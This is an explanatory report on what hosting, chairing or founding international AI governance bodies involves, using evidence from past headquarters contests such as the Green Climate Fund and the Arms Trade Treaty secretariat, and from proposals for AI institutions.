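# What a country needs to host or lead an international AI governance body

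## What it means to host or lead an international AI body

International AI governance is the work states do together on artificial intelligence, such as agreeing on principles, setting technical standards and pooling research on risks. Until a few years ago, they did most of it in organisations built for other purposes. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI. Since 2023, governments have also created bodies and meetings that deal only with AI, and several countries want to host or lead them. A new intergovernmental organisation has its seat in Shanghai, Switzerland will hold the next global AI summit in Geneva, and South Korea plans a campus for the AI work of UN agencies.

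No single world authority for AI exists for a country to host. Governments have so far built overlapping forums instead, and "hosting" or "leading" means something different in each. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI have called for a central authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution essay (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), argues against this. It contends that AI changes too fast, and states' interests differ too much, for a central body to keep up, whereas if one of several overlapping forums fails, the others can carry on.

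### Hosting, chairing, convening and founding

A host country is the state where an international body has its headquarters or its secretariat, the permanent staff that runs the body from day to day. The country and the body normally sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that defines the body's legal status, privileges and immunities. Switzerland, for example, hosts the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the ITU's general secretariat invited member states by letter (ITU, 2026). The meeting's chairs, rather than the Swiss government, were responsible for choosing the topics.

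Chairing means presiding over a process, wherever it takes place. In October 2026 the president of the UN General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, to co-chair the second Dialogue, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the co-chairs identify the main topics and draft the summary. The 2027 co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities of AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. South Korea will do this work in New York, and neither the venue nor the secretariat will be in South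 Korea.

A country that convenes a summit organises one meeting and shapes its theme. Switzerland is doing this for the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the department for environment, transport, energy and communications in charge of preparations and gave overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN. The Council expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda. The role is temporary, and the United Arab Emirates takes over for 2028.

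Founding means creating a new organisation, usually by treaty. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Chinese state news agency reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026). All 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Russia, are founders, but only China is also the host.

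Leading a body is broader than hosting one. It means setting the body's agenda, which a state can do by founding, chairing, funding or staffing the body or by supplying expertise, wherever the body is based. The UK led through staffing in 2024, when AISI, the British government's AI institute, coordinated an international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Expertise can have a similar effect. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads a project at the Geneva-based ITU to build a shared system for testing AI models.

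### The main bodies in December 2026

Six bodies and forums account for most of the current competition.

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish an annual assessment of research on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 as a body within the UN, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates its secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.
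- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution. It has no permanent home and alternates between Geneva, where it first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, and New York, where it will meet on 3 and 4 May 2027.
- The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park, at the invitation of the UK government. The series moves with its host, and after Seoul, Paris and New Delhi the Geneva meeting will be the fifth, by the count of the Swiss communications office in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
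- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that test advanced AI. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*; it has a coordinator, the UK, but no headquarters.
- WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, which its 29 founding members created by treaty. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation on AI and make the technology beneficial, safe and fair.
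- The Global AI Hub is a planned centre in South Korea for the AI work of several UN agencies and other international organisations. The South Korean government declared its "vision" for the hub in Seoul on 21 May 2026, together with nine international organisations and five development banks, as Digital Today reported in *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*.

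The panel is much further along than the hub. Its 40 members took office in February 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March. They presented their first report at the July Dialogue, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. For the hub, South Korea signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies in March 2026, according to Gokce (2026) in *South Korea signs letter of intent with 6 UN agencies*. The ITU described the ceremony in May as a launch in *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (ITU, 2026), but the government had still not picked a site by late November. The city of Incheon, which wants the campus, expected a decision around February 2027, as the Korean reporter 김 (2026) wrote in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*.

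The network of institutes has changed in character since 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members adopted its present name, which omits the word "safety", and the UK became coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not on that list, and Xinhua does not name the United States among the founders of WAICO.

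Hosting a UN forum on AI can give a country influence over topics, staff and working methods, along with visitors and prestige, but not control over AI. The United Nations states that neither the panel nor the Dialogue is a regulator, and neither covers military AI. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, told the July meetings in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

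### Three capacities and the diplomatic factors

Governments that bid for these roles tend to cite their strength in AI. That strength has at least three parts, and a country may have one without the others.

The most visible is the ability to build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time. That standard rises over time, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary now. Analysts often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for its capability. Few countries have companies that can pay for the compute a frontier model needs. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate, now almost two years old, that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. An AI middle power is a country with a substantial economy, market or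 regulator but no developer of frontier models.

Corporate AI adoption is the extent to which a country's firms use AI, and statisticians usually report it as the share of firms that do. It can be high in a country that develops no frontier models, since a bank or a shipyard can pay to use a foreign one.

Institutional capacity covers the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and procedures with which a state can govern AI and support an international body. The two tasks need different people. AISI's work testing leading models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities is part of governing AI. The Swiss departments preparing the Geneva summit are doing support work, which is largely diplomacy, budgeting and logistics. Some rankings merge all of this into a composite index, a single score that the compilers produce by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators.

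Diplomatic factors (votes, alliances, neutrality, trust and regional balance) are separate from these technical and administrative resources. They affected even the UN panel, which is a scientific body. The General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise and for geographical and gender balance, and it allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, but the United States objected to the result. According to the Inquirer, its representative told other governments that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence, and complained that the selection lacked transparency. More expertise on the panel would not have answered these objections, which concerned control and procedure.

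### Three senses of "requirement"

People mean three different things by a "requirement" for a country to host or lead an AI body.

A formal condition is a rule that a candidate must satisfy. For the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It set no condition about AI capability, so Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people, can share the chair with South Korea.

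Having money ready may improve a country's chances of being chosen as host, even if no rule requires it. In *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council confirmed its offer to hold the 2027 summit and said it had secured the funding. The final decision was due three weeks later at the New Delhi summit. The procedure for reaching that decision was unclear even to the Swiss, who had told MLex that they were still discussing the steps with India (*Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit*, 2025). The secured funding plausibly made the offer easier to accept, though the outcome alone cannot establish that it did.

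A bidder's claim is a statement that a country, or someone speaking for it, makes in its own favour. Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when announcing the 2027 summit in New Delhi. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The day after the WAICO signing, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) called China "a global leader in AI development", citing core AI industries worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and over 6,200 AI enterprises. Such claims may well be true, but speakers choose which figures to quote, and the size of a country's AI industry does not show whether it can run an international organisation.

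The same asset can fall under any of the three headings. A rent-free office building is a claim when a mayor promises it, an advantage if the voting governments prefer bids that include one, and a formal condition if the call for bids requires it.

The quality of the evidence differs for each sense. Formal conditions are the easiest to establish because they are written down in treaties, resolutions or calls for bids, and the records of earlier host selections contain many of them. Researchers can also use those records to compare winners with losers, but there are few cases and the countries differ in many ways, so any advantage inferred from the comparison is only probable. Researchers who propose designs for new AI bodies start from the tasks and work out what the host would have to supply. Their conclusions are about what a body would need to function, but governments may choose a host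 for other reasons.

National statistics and composite indices are most useful for checking bidders' claims. A survey of firms can confirm or refute a minister's statement that the country's companies lead in using AI, but it cannot show whether any other government cared about that lead. The records of bids and foundings from 2023 to 2026 show what bidders claimed and occasionally include a formal condition, but where only one country came forward, there is no losing bid to compare. Analysts do try to weigh technical strength against votes and trust, and some have watched negotiations from the inside. Their judgements are still opinions, often from people who work in one of the countries with a stake in the result.

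## How host countries of earlier international bodies were chosen

In 2012 six countries competed to host the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. Governments had agreed to create it two years earlier under the UN climate convention. The Fund's board set written criteria for a host, had a committee check the offers, and voted in secret. Enough of this is on record to compare the criteria with the result, which matched them only loosely.

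### What the Green Climate Fund wanted from a host

The parties to the climate convention set four criteria, and the board expanded on them in the Green Climate Fund's *Selection of the host country of the Fund*. The first was the ability to give the Fund legal personality, meaning the standing to sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The board wanted to know how and how soon each country would do this. *South Korea to host Green Climate Fund* (Williams, 2012) reports that the World Bank, which looked after the Fund's money as interim trustee, questioned whether it could enter into legal arrangements with a body in the Fund's position. Gilbert Metcalf, the American board member, thought that legal uncertainty put contributions at risk. Omar El-Arini of Egypt replied that the Bank had once signed with an ozone fund that had no host country agreement yet.

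Privileges and immunities came next. They keep a host's courts, police and tax offices out of an organisation's work, and the host grants them in the headquarters agreement. The Green Climate Fund's *Terms of reference for the selection of the host countries/cities*, issued in 2025 for its regional offices, requires the agreement to make the Fund immune from every form of legal process, protect its premises and archives from search and its assets from seizure, and exempt it from taxes and customs duties. The Fund's officials, board members and experts must be free to speak in their official role and cannot be arrested or tried for what they do in it. They and their families must be able to enter and leave the country without immigration restrictions and, in an international crisis, to go home on the same terms as diplomats.

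Hosts do not always give this much. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States places the headquarters district in New York under the UN's "control and authority", but American federal, state and local law applies there, and American courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the agreement or the general convention on UN immunities provides otherwise (Johnson 2015, *Location, Location, Location*, a draft paper on how states choose headquarters). A more generous offer can win an organisation over. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, left Geneva for Vienna in 1965 after Vienna granted its employees complete diplomatic and fiscal privileges, according to Groen (2022), in *‘Walking the extra mile’*, a Leiden University thesis on how cities attract international organisations.

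The criterion on financial arrangements and on administrative and logistical support was mostly about the building the Fund would occupy. The board wanted to know who would own it, how long the Fund could stay, who would furnish it, and who would pay for major repairs, ordinary maintenance, electricity, water, telecommunications and security. It also asked for any direct contribution to running costs. The criterion then listed many local conditions, including embassies, flights, hospitals, hotels, schools, housing, visas and work permits for spouses. Under the fourth criterion, countries could add any other information they wished.

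Climate expertise was only a minor part of the criteria. The board said it "could" also consider three things specific to a financial institution: the city's financial transaction system, its cost of living, and whether the Fund could quickly recruit and keep specialists in fund management, climate change and development finance. The local conditions included the presence of other organisations that work on climate and development. The points about specialists and nearby organisations concerned the people a secretariat could hire or meet in the city, and neither required the host to have a strong record in climate science, clean technology or emissions cuts.

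### From six candidates to Songdo

The board assigned the evaluation of the bids to a committee of six of its members, three from developed and three from developing countries. The UNFCCC, the climate convention's secretariat, lists them as from Indonesia, Egypt, Spain, Belize, the United States and the Czech Republic. Members from candidate countries could not take part. The committee met the bidders, could visit their cities, and let each bidder check the draft evaluation of its offer for errors. It had to agree on its report by consensus, and the report could not rank the bids or make a recommendation.

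The committee used a traffic-light system to rate the candidates under five headings: legal status, privileges and immunities, financial arrangements, administrative and logistical support, and local facilities. Groen gives the ratings and the order in which the candidates were eliminated.

| Candidate | Committee's rating | Result of the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Geneva) | All green | Out in round 1 |
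| Mexico (Mexico City) | Yellow for local facilities | Out in round 2 |
| Poland (Warsaw) | Red for privileges and immunities | Out in round 3 |
| Namibia (Windhoek) | Yellow for legal status and local facilities | Out in round 4 |
| Germany (Bonn) | All green | Lost the final round |
| South Korea (Songdo) | All green | Won |

Both finalists met all the criteria, so the criteria may have influenced the result. But Switzerland also met them all and was eliminated first, while Poland lasted two rounds longer despite a red rating on one of the convention's own criteria.

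Switzerland offered the Green Climate Fund rent-free offices in the World Meteorological Organization's building, 3 million Swiss francs a year for operations from 2014 to 2016, and another million a year to help developing countries with work related to the Fund. It also offered money for office equipment and access to the Swiss labour market for spouses of staff. In the final presentations, Switzerland pointed to the more than 32 international organisations already in Geneva. South Korea instead promised that the Fund would be its "only child", according to *Inching Forward* by Schalatek (2012), who followed the meeting as a civil society observer. Germany stressed its support for climate finance and its energy transition. Mexico recalled that it had first proposed a green fund, and Poland offered itself as a bridge between rich and poor countries. Namibia, backed by the African Union,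 argued that developing countries should move from the periphery to the centre of climate action.

By the October meeting, South Korea had also paid about $2.1 million into the Fund's trust fund, nearly 60% of all the money received, according to the accounts that Schalatek reproduces. Germany had not yet paid the roughly $1 million it had pledged. The board was meeting in Songdo itself, and the South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak, attended a reception on the eve of the three-day meeting and returned within an hour of the decision to thank the members.

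The Green Climate Fund's 24 board members voted on a host country behind closed doors for two and a half hours. In each round, the country with the fewest votes was eliminated. The board then adopted the winner by consensus, and its formal decision of 20 October records only that consensus. The board never published the vote counts, but at Namibia's urging, each losing country received written notice of how many votes it had won and the round in which it was eliminated. Every bidder except Namibia had a member or an alternate on the board.

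Because the ballots were sealed, nobody can say for certain why South Korea won, but Schalatek suggests several reasons. South Korea was the first country to pay into the Fund without a treaty obligation to finance climate action abroad, and richer countries hoped that other emerging economies would follow. Some developed countries wanted distance between the Fund and the convention's secretariat in Bonn. South Korea was also in a fast-growing region, and Seoul already hosted the Global Green Growth Institute, to which several board members' countries belonged. Of these reasons, only South Korea's financial contribution and its hosting of the Institute matched anything in the written criteria.

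An employee of the UN's Geneva office told Groen that three European candidates had split the European vote. This could explain why Geneva was eliminated so early, but it explains the final result less well, because Europe's supporters could have regrouped behind Bonn once Geneva and Warsaw were out. De Nevers and MacDonald's *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund* describes the choice of South Korea as a break with the post-war practice of placing headquarters in Europe or the United States.

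### Scores, shortlists and a weather centre

In 2025 the Fund tried a more numerical method for its regional offices. Its terms set three conditions that candidates had to meet before they were scored. The country had to count as a developing country under the climate convention and commit to a speedy host country agreement. The city had to have one of the two best grades in a UN classification of hardship at duty stations. A weakness like the one Poland received a red light for in 2012 could now exclude a bid.

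Candidates that passed received a score out of 100, with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Flights within the region | 25% |
| Local conditions (health care, housing, safety, climate, amenities) | 20% |
| Telecommunications and digital connectivity | 12.5% |
| International schools | 12.5% |
| Embassies and consulates of countries in the region | 10% |
| Climate finance institutions and UN agencies in the city | 10% |
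| Work opportunities for staff members' partners | 10% |

This time the body's subject was a formal criterion, worth 10% of the score, but schools counted for more. A city earned those subject points for the banks, agencies and investors already there, and the government's own knowledge of climate policy earned none. The Fund also considered, without scoring them, its own costs and any money or office space the host would contribute. It described such contributions as optional.

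The terms attracted bids from 47 countries, according to the Green Climate Fund's 2025 count. In March 2026 the board again voted by secret ballot. The Fund's *Regional presence* (2026) says the shortlists reflected high scores, low costs, the board's earlier principles and the need for geographical representation. The shortlists were unranked, and board members did not see the vote count until four rounds were over. The Fund then named Panama City, Amman, Nairobi and Abidjan as hosts.

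Some members distrusted how the shortlist was drawn from the scores. *UPDATES* (2026), the bulletin of the observer network GCF Watch, reports that Egypt's member complained that a high-scoring bid from an Arab League country was missing. The Secretariat's first presentation had included Costa Rica, Bahrain and Oman, but none of them remained by the vote three days later. Members also disagreed about how much the scores should count. *Historic step* (Chatterjee, 2026) quotes the Saudi member as asking the board to "adhere to the technical assessment" and not to politicise the choice, though he also argued for an office in an Arabic-speaking country. Germany's member wanted to prioritise political relevance, operational stability and climate ambition. The scoring therefore helped decide which cities reached the ballot, and the board members decided the rest.

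In a 2020 European contest, a panel made the decision instead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, based in Reading, England, is an independent intergovernmental organisation rather than an EU agency, but the EU pays for its work on the Copernicus programme. After Brexit, that work needed a site inside the EU with about 250 workplaces. Groen recounts that nine bids emerged from the centre's 23 member states and that Utrecht withdrew before the deadline. The panel, made up of member states that were not bidding, chose Bonn. Germany had offered a 16-storey tower and temporary offices, and Helsinki supported the bid, hoping to get a smaller scientific hub.

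The reasons Groen quotes from the weather centre's panel are that Bonn had numerous UN agencies and lay within a few hundred kilometres of several other EU countries. Neither reason concerns meteorology. Groen leaves open whether the tower, the Finnish partnership, Chancellor Angela Merkel's standing in Europe or luck made the difference. There is no record in any of these contests of a rule that the host be a leader in the body's subject. The Green Climate Fund came closest, with an optional criterion in 2012 and a criterion worth a tenth of the score in 2025.

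### The Arms Trade Treaty: 32, 21, 14

The Arms Trade Treaty sets rules for international sales of conventional weapons. In August 2015 its members met in Cancún, Mexico, to choose a seat for its secretariat, an office that would start with three employees. The candidates were Geneva, Vienna and Port of Spain in Trinidad and Tobago. The members voted in two rounds, and Groen gives the counts for both.

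| City | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Spain | 32 | 32 |
| Geneva | 21 | 35 |
| Vienna | 14 | out |

Sixty-seven states voted. A city needed two thirds of the votes, or 45, to win in the first round. Port of Spain received 32, Geneva 21 and Vienna 14. Vienna then dropped out, and the threshold fell to a simple majority of 34. Port of Spain gained no votes, while Geneva gained 14, the number Vienna had held, and won 35 to 32.

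Because the ballot was secret, the totals show only the net movement of votes. The most obvious explanation is that all of Vienna's supporters moved to Geneva, but the totals would be the same if two of them had gone to Port of Spain and two of Port of Spain's supporters had gone to Geneva. The result was close enough that Port of Spain would have won by 34 to 33 if two of Geneva's final votes had gone to it instead.

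If a panel had scored the three cities for offices, flights, staff and legal protection, removing Vienna would not have changed which of the other two ranked higher. In Cancún, their order reversed once Vienna was out. This could have happened without any government changing its mind, because those that preferred Vienna could have had Geneva as their second choice all along. A bidder in such a contest has to be acceptable to its rivals' supporters, which a merit score does not measure.

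The voting rule also affected the result. If members had agreed to choose the city with the most votes in a single round, the same first preferences would have sent the secretariat to the Caribbean. A better scoring formula cannot remove the underlying disagreement. Some governments may have wanted a seat in the developing world, and others a seat where they already had diplomats. A panel would have to weight these preferences before it could add up any points, and choosing the weights would then be the political decision.

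The Swiss bid was two pages long, including the cover. It promised free offices for four years, a financial contribution for the first years, immunities, and help for families settling in. Groen considers it limited compared with the other offers, except in facilities and logistics, where Geneva was hard to match because 68 of the treaty's 72 member states at the time had permanent missions there. The Swiss also pointed to the 55 disarmament ambassadors accredited in the city. One of Groen's interviewees said African diplomats asked how they would even get to Trinidad. The Swiss lobbied for several hours between the two rounds, and so few votes separated the cities that this may well have decided the outcome.

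South Korea lost through a similar reversal in April 2012, six months before it won the Green Climate Fund. Representatives of 103 countries were voting on where to base IPBES, a scientific body on biodiversity. The UN Environment Programme had circulated criteria, such as transport links, a capable local workforce and immunity for the organisation. Johnson reports that the South Korean bid addressed them carefully and offered to cover more than half of the annual operating budget. South Korea led Germany in every round but the last, which Germany won.

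### Where states have put their headquarters

Johnson's paper starts from that defeat and asks whether headquarters keep going to the same few Western countries and, if so, why. As a standard of comparison, Johnson uses the advice in a 1945 guide to the subject by C. Wilfred Jenks, an official of the International Labour Organization, and sorts it into three aims.

Functionality means an organisation can do its daily work. The site should have good flight connections and telecommunications, an educated local workforce, a widely used official language and other international organisations nearby. Stability means freedom from war, civil unrest and sharp swings in the currency. Protection from the host's influence requires strong legal immunities, a long-established democracy and unconditional funding. It also means avoiding great powers and even capital cities, where officials have the motive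 and the opportunity to interfere.

Johnson expects states to agree readily on functionality and stability but to be half-hearted about protection, because governments dislike another state having informal influence over an organisation yet would be glad to have it themselves. The choice of New York for the UN fits this. Britain and France advised against any great power, but the majority agreed with the Soviet Union and China, which favoured the United States. The committee in charge then required the UN to be at least three hours' travel from Washington. American officials were neutral in public but privately expected hosting to bring leadership, prestige and about $20 million a year for the economy. John D. Rockefeller Jr. gave $8.5 million for the land, New York City added land and works worth more than $15 million, and Congress lent $65 million without interest.

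To go beyond one case, Johnson used the Correlates of War dataset, a standard academic record of states and their organisations. It includes intergovernmental organisations that have at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and a plenary session at least once every ten years. In 2000, 334 such organisations were operating. Johnson added the host state of each and noted whether it was one of seven great powers or one of 32 "full" democracies in a widely used index of political regimes.

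Hosting was heavily concentrated. Seventeen states each hosted five or more headquarters, 171 in all, or about half of the total. Nine countries hosted 49 of the 55 organisations with global rather than regional membership.

| Host country | All headquarters, 2000 | Global organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| France | 27 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 4 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 11 |
| United States | 18 | 9 |
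| Belgium | 12 | 3 |
| Italy | 10 | 4 |
| Austria | 7 | 2 |
| Canada | 6 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 3 |

All nine are established democracies in Western Europe or North America, as Jenks would have wanted. But three are great powers, which together hosted 24 of the 55 global organisations. China and Japan each hosted fewer than five organisations of any kind. Mexico, Russia, Senegal, Burkina Faso and Saudi Arabia were also among the countries that hosted five or more, but none of these five hosted a global body or was on the list of full democracies.

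Johnson examined only two of the theory's predictions, about great powers and democracy, and both concern protection from the host. The draft does not test whether good airports or a steady currency help a country become a host, because Johnson planned to use the measures of functionality and stability as control variables in a later statistical analysis. Rich democracies tend to have both advantages, so the raw counts cannot separate their effects from those of democracy. The dataset also leaves out the places that states considered and rejected.

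Two of Johnson's other cases suggest that fear of the host's influence can still matter. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization moved from Washington to Rome partly because American meddling frustrated its staff. In 2013 Qatar tried to take the International Civil Aviation Organization from Montreal. It offered to build and maintain new premises and pay for moving staff, and it criticised Canada's taxes, visa process and flight connections. An international transport workers' federation objected to putting a UN agency under the influence of an undemocratic government, Canada lobbied hard, and Qatar withdrew. Johnson writes that the complaints about flights and visas were partly a pretext, since Qatar had privately asked other Middle Eastern governments to help it punish Canada for its policy on Israel.

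### What distinguished winning bids from losing ones

Groen's thesis focuses on the bidders rather than on geography. It compares one successful and one failed bid from each of four cities: Geneva, The Hague, Vienna and Copenhagen.

- Geneva lost the Green Climate Fund and won the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat.
- The Hague won the International Criminal Court and failed to attract the private fundraising division of UNICEF, the UN children's agency.
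- Vienna lost the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat and won Sustainable Energy for All, an international body on access to energy.
- Copenhagen lost Sustainable Energy for All and won the UN Office for Project Services.

The eight cases involve six organisations because two of the contests appear twice, once from the winner's side and once from a loser's. Comparing the same city across contests helps rule out factors that barely changed. Geneva's airport, neutrality and cost of living were much the same in 2012 and 2015, so they can hardly explain why it lost one contest and won the other.

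Groen drew on about 175 interviews with 150 people and more than 200 documents, including bid books, policy papers and council records. Groen set out seven expectations, mostly from the academic literature on governance networks. These networks are the groups of ministries, city offices, agencies and outside partners that prepare a bid together. According to that literature, a bid should do better when it matches the government's existing policies and when the people preparing it share priorities and cooperate well. Groen also expected bids to succeed when the bidders' priorities matched those of people who worked for international organisations in the city, and when the network was large and diverse.

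Contrary to expectation, Groen found no clear link between a bid's success and how well its participants thought they had cooperated, and bids more closely aligned with existing policy did no better. It mattered more that bidders looked outward and considered what the organisation and its employees needed. Networks did better when they were diverse, particularly if they included businesses, academics and charities, and when they had more than one central person. In some cases, involving a senior politician seemed to improve the chances.

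For the Geneva chapter, Groen asked different groups to rank what matters to an international organisation in a city, then compared the rankings using a correlation coefficient that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation between the Swiss team and staff of international organisations was 0.47 for the failed climate bid and 0.65 for the successful arms treaty bid. The correlation between the team and other Swiss officials hardly changed, from 0.59 to 0.61. These results would fit the explanation that understanding the organisations mattered more than agreement at home, although Groen warns that the numbers of observations are small.

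The finding about policy alignment is less secure, at least for Geneva, where the failed bid was better aligned on only one of two measures. Groen checked whether each element of a bid appeared in national and city policies, and then whether the policies treated it in any depth. The winning bid scored higher on the first measure, at 83% against 67%, and the losing bid scored higher on the second, at 67% against 58%.

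Participants also thought that the body's subject mattered, even though no rule said so. One member of the Swiss team said Geneva lost the climate fund because it "is not a climate and ecological hot spot", though it is one for health, trade and humanitarian work. Swiss officials and employees of international organisations both put the presence of relevant centres nearby at or near the top of their lists. In the arms treaty contest, Geneva had a cluster of ambassadors, campaigners and neighbouring organisations with relevant expertise, and the Swiss made full use of it. This expertise probably improved their chances, but it did not include any Swiss lead in making or controlling weapons.

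The 2012 defeat, which Groen's interviewees described as an "electroshock", led the Swiss government, the canton and the city to work together more closely. They also changed how they paid for building renovations and security, and drew up an action plan in June 2013. The budget for attracting and supporting international organisations rose from its normal 72.4 million Swiss francs to 117.2 million for 2016 to 2019.

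### How far this applies to AI

Past contests are a fair guide to AI bodies whose members will vote on a seat. As in Cancún, the result will depend on second choices, the other candidates and the balloting rule, even if a candidate has a strong AI industry. The record also suggests that a host must be able to grant immunities quickly and provide a usable building, and that early funding can help but does not decide the outcome. South Korea, which is now bidding for AI offices, has both won and lost such contests.

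The comparison is weaker for subject expertise. Climate finance specialists can move to Songdo, and disarmament diplomats can meet wherever their governments keep missions. But companies in the United States and China own the leading AI models and the data centres that run them, and employ most of the people who build them. A secretariat elsewhere cannot solve that by recruiting. None of the six organisations in Groen's study depended on access to a technology that private firms in two countries control. Earlier criteria may therefore have left out expertise only because earlier bodies could obtain it from anywhere.

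Jenks's advice against choosing great powers as hosts would also exclude the two countries with most of the AI expertise. He warned that other great powers were unlikely to accept a site dominated by one of them, which is a problem for an AI body because the leading developers of AI are rivals. Johnson's counts show that states have often ignored this advice, but in favour of France, Britain and the United States, and the counts stop in 2000. They do not show whether governments would accept either AI leader as a host today, or whether the rivalry gives a third country such as Switzerland a better chance. The thesis does not answer these questions either, because it covers only small and medium-sized cities in Western Europe.

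## What different kinds of AI body would need from their host

The Green Climate Fund could recruit its specialists after it had settled in Songdo. Whether an AI body could do the same depends on its work, since a panel that reviews research needs much less from its surroundings than a laboratory that trains models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible tasks into four kinds of institution: an expert commission, an organisation that sets and monitors standards, a "collaborative" that spreads access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Several of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions would have to deal with. The paper proposes no locations, but each task gives a fair idea of what a host would have to supply.

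### Expert commissions and standard-setters

The commission would resemble the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Its experts would assess existing research and report where they agree, much as the new UN panel on AI does. They would therefore need no models or computing power of their own.

The difficulty in staffing the commission is finding enough people who work at the forefront of the field, and enough research for them to review. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. They suggest the commission could hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more research. The commission would also need to insulate its experts from the governments that nominate them.

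Most of the work of a body that writes expert reports on AI does not depend on the host. The experts can stay at their own universities, and only a small secretariat needs an office. The host would have to give visiting experts the usual right of entry and immunities, and an existing organisation such as the UN can already offer that protection.

A standard-setting organisation would write safety rules for advanced AI, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they do. The more intrusive the checks, the more it would need from its host. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and examine whether governments have adopted and enforced the rules. An AI body of this sort would mainly employ lawyers, former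 regulators and auditors who travel, and would not need to run AI models itself.

Inspecting large data centres would be the most intrusive option. The body would need engineers and a secure place to store what they learn, since companies would worry about their trade secrets and governments about their state secrets. But most large data centres are in the United States and China, so a host elsewhere could not give inspectors access to most of them. Ho and colleagues stress that the rules should apply above all to countries whose firms are at the frontier, and the choice of host city cannot ensure that those countries join.

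### Belfield's agency and the chip supply

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, developed the inspection model in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposed an International AI Agency with three tasks, all borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): developing safety standards for frontier models, monitoring compliance, and promoting research and the sharing of benefits.

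The agency would grow in five phases.

1. National AI institutes evaluate new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods through their international network.
3. Governments turn these methods into common standards at the AI summits.
4. Monitors compare companies' conduct with their promises, and test ways to check remotely how companies use their chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

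Most of the early work would take place in national institutes and at summits, although Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the summits. Inspections would come late. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding, and Soviet objections to on-site inspection had long held up arms control. To protect trade secrets, Belfield would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, which they would check for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

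The agency would need technical staff, some access to models for testing, secure archives and legal immunity. Its host would need to provide the archives and the immunity. The country where a data centre is located would have to grant the right to enter it.

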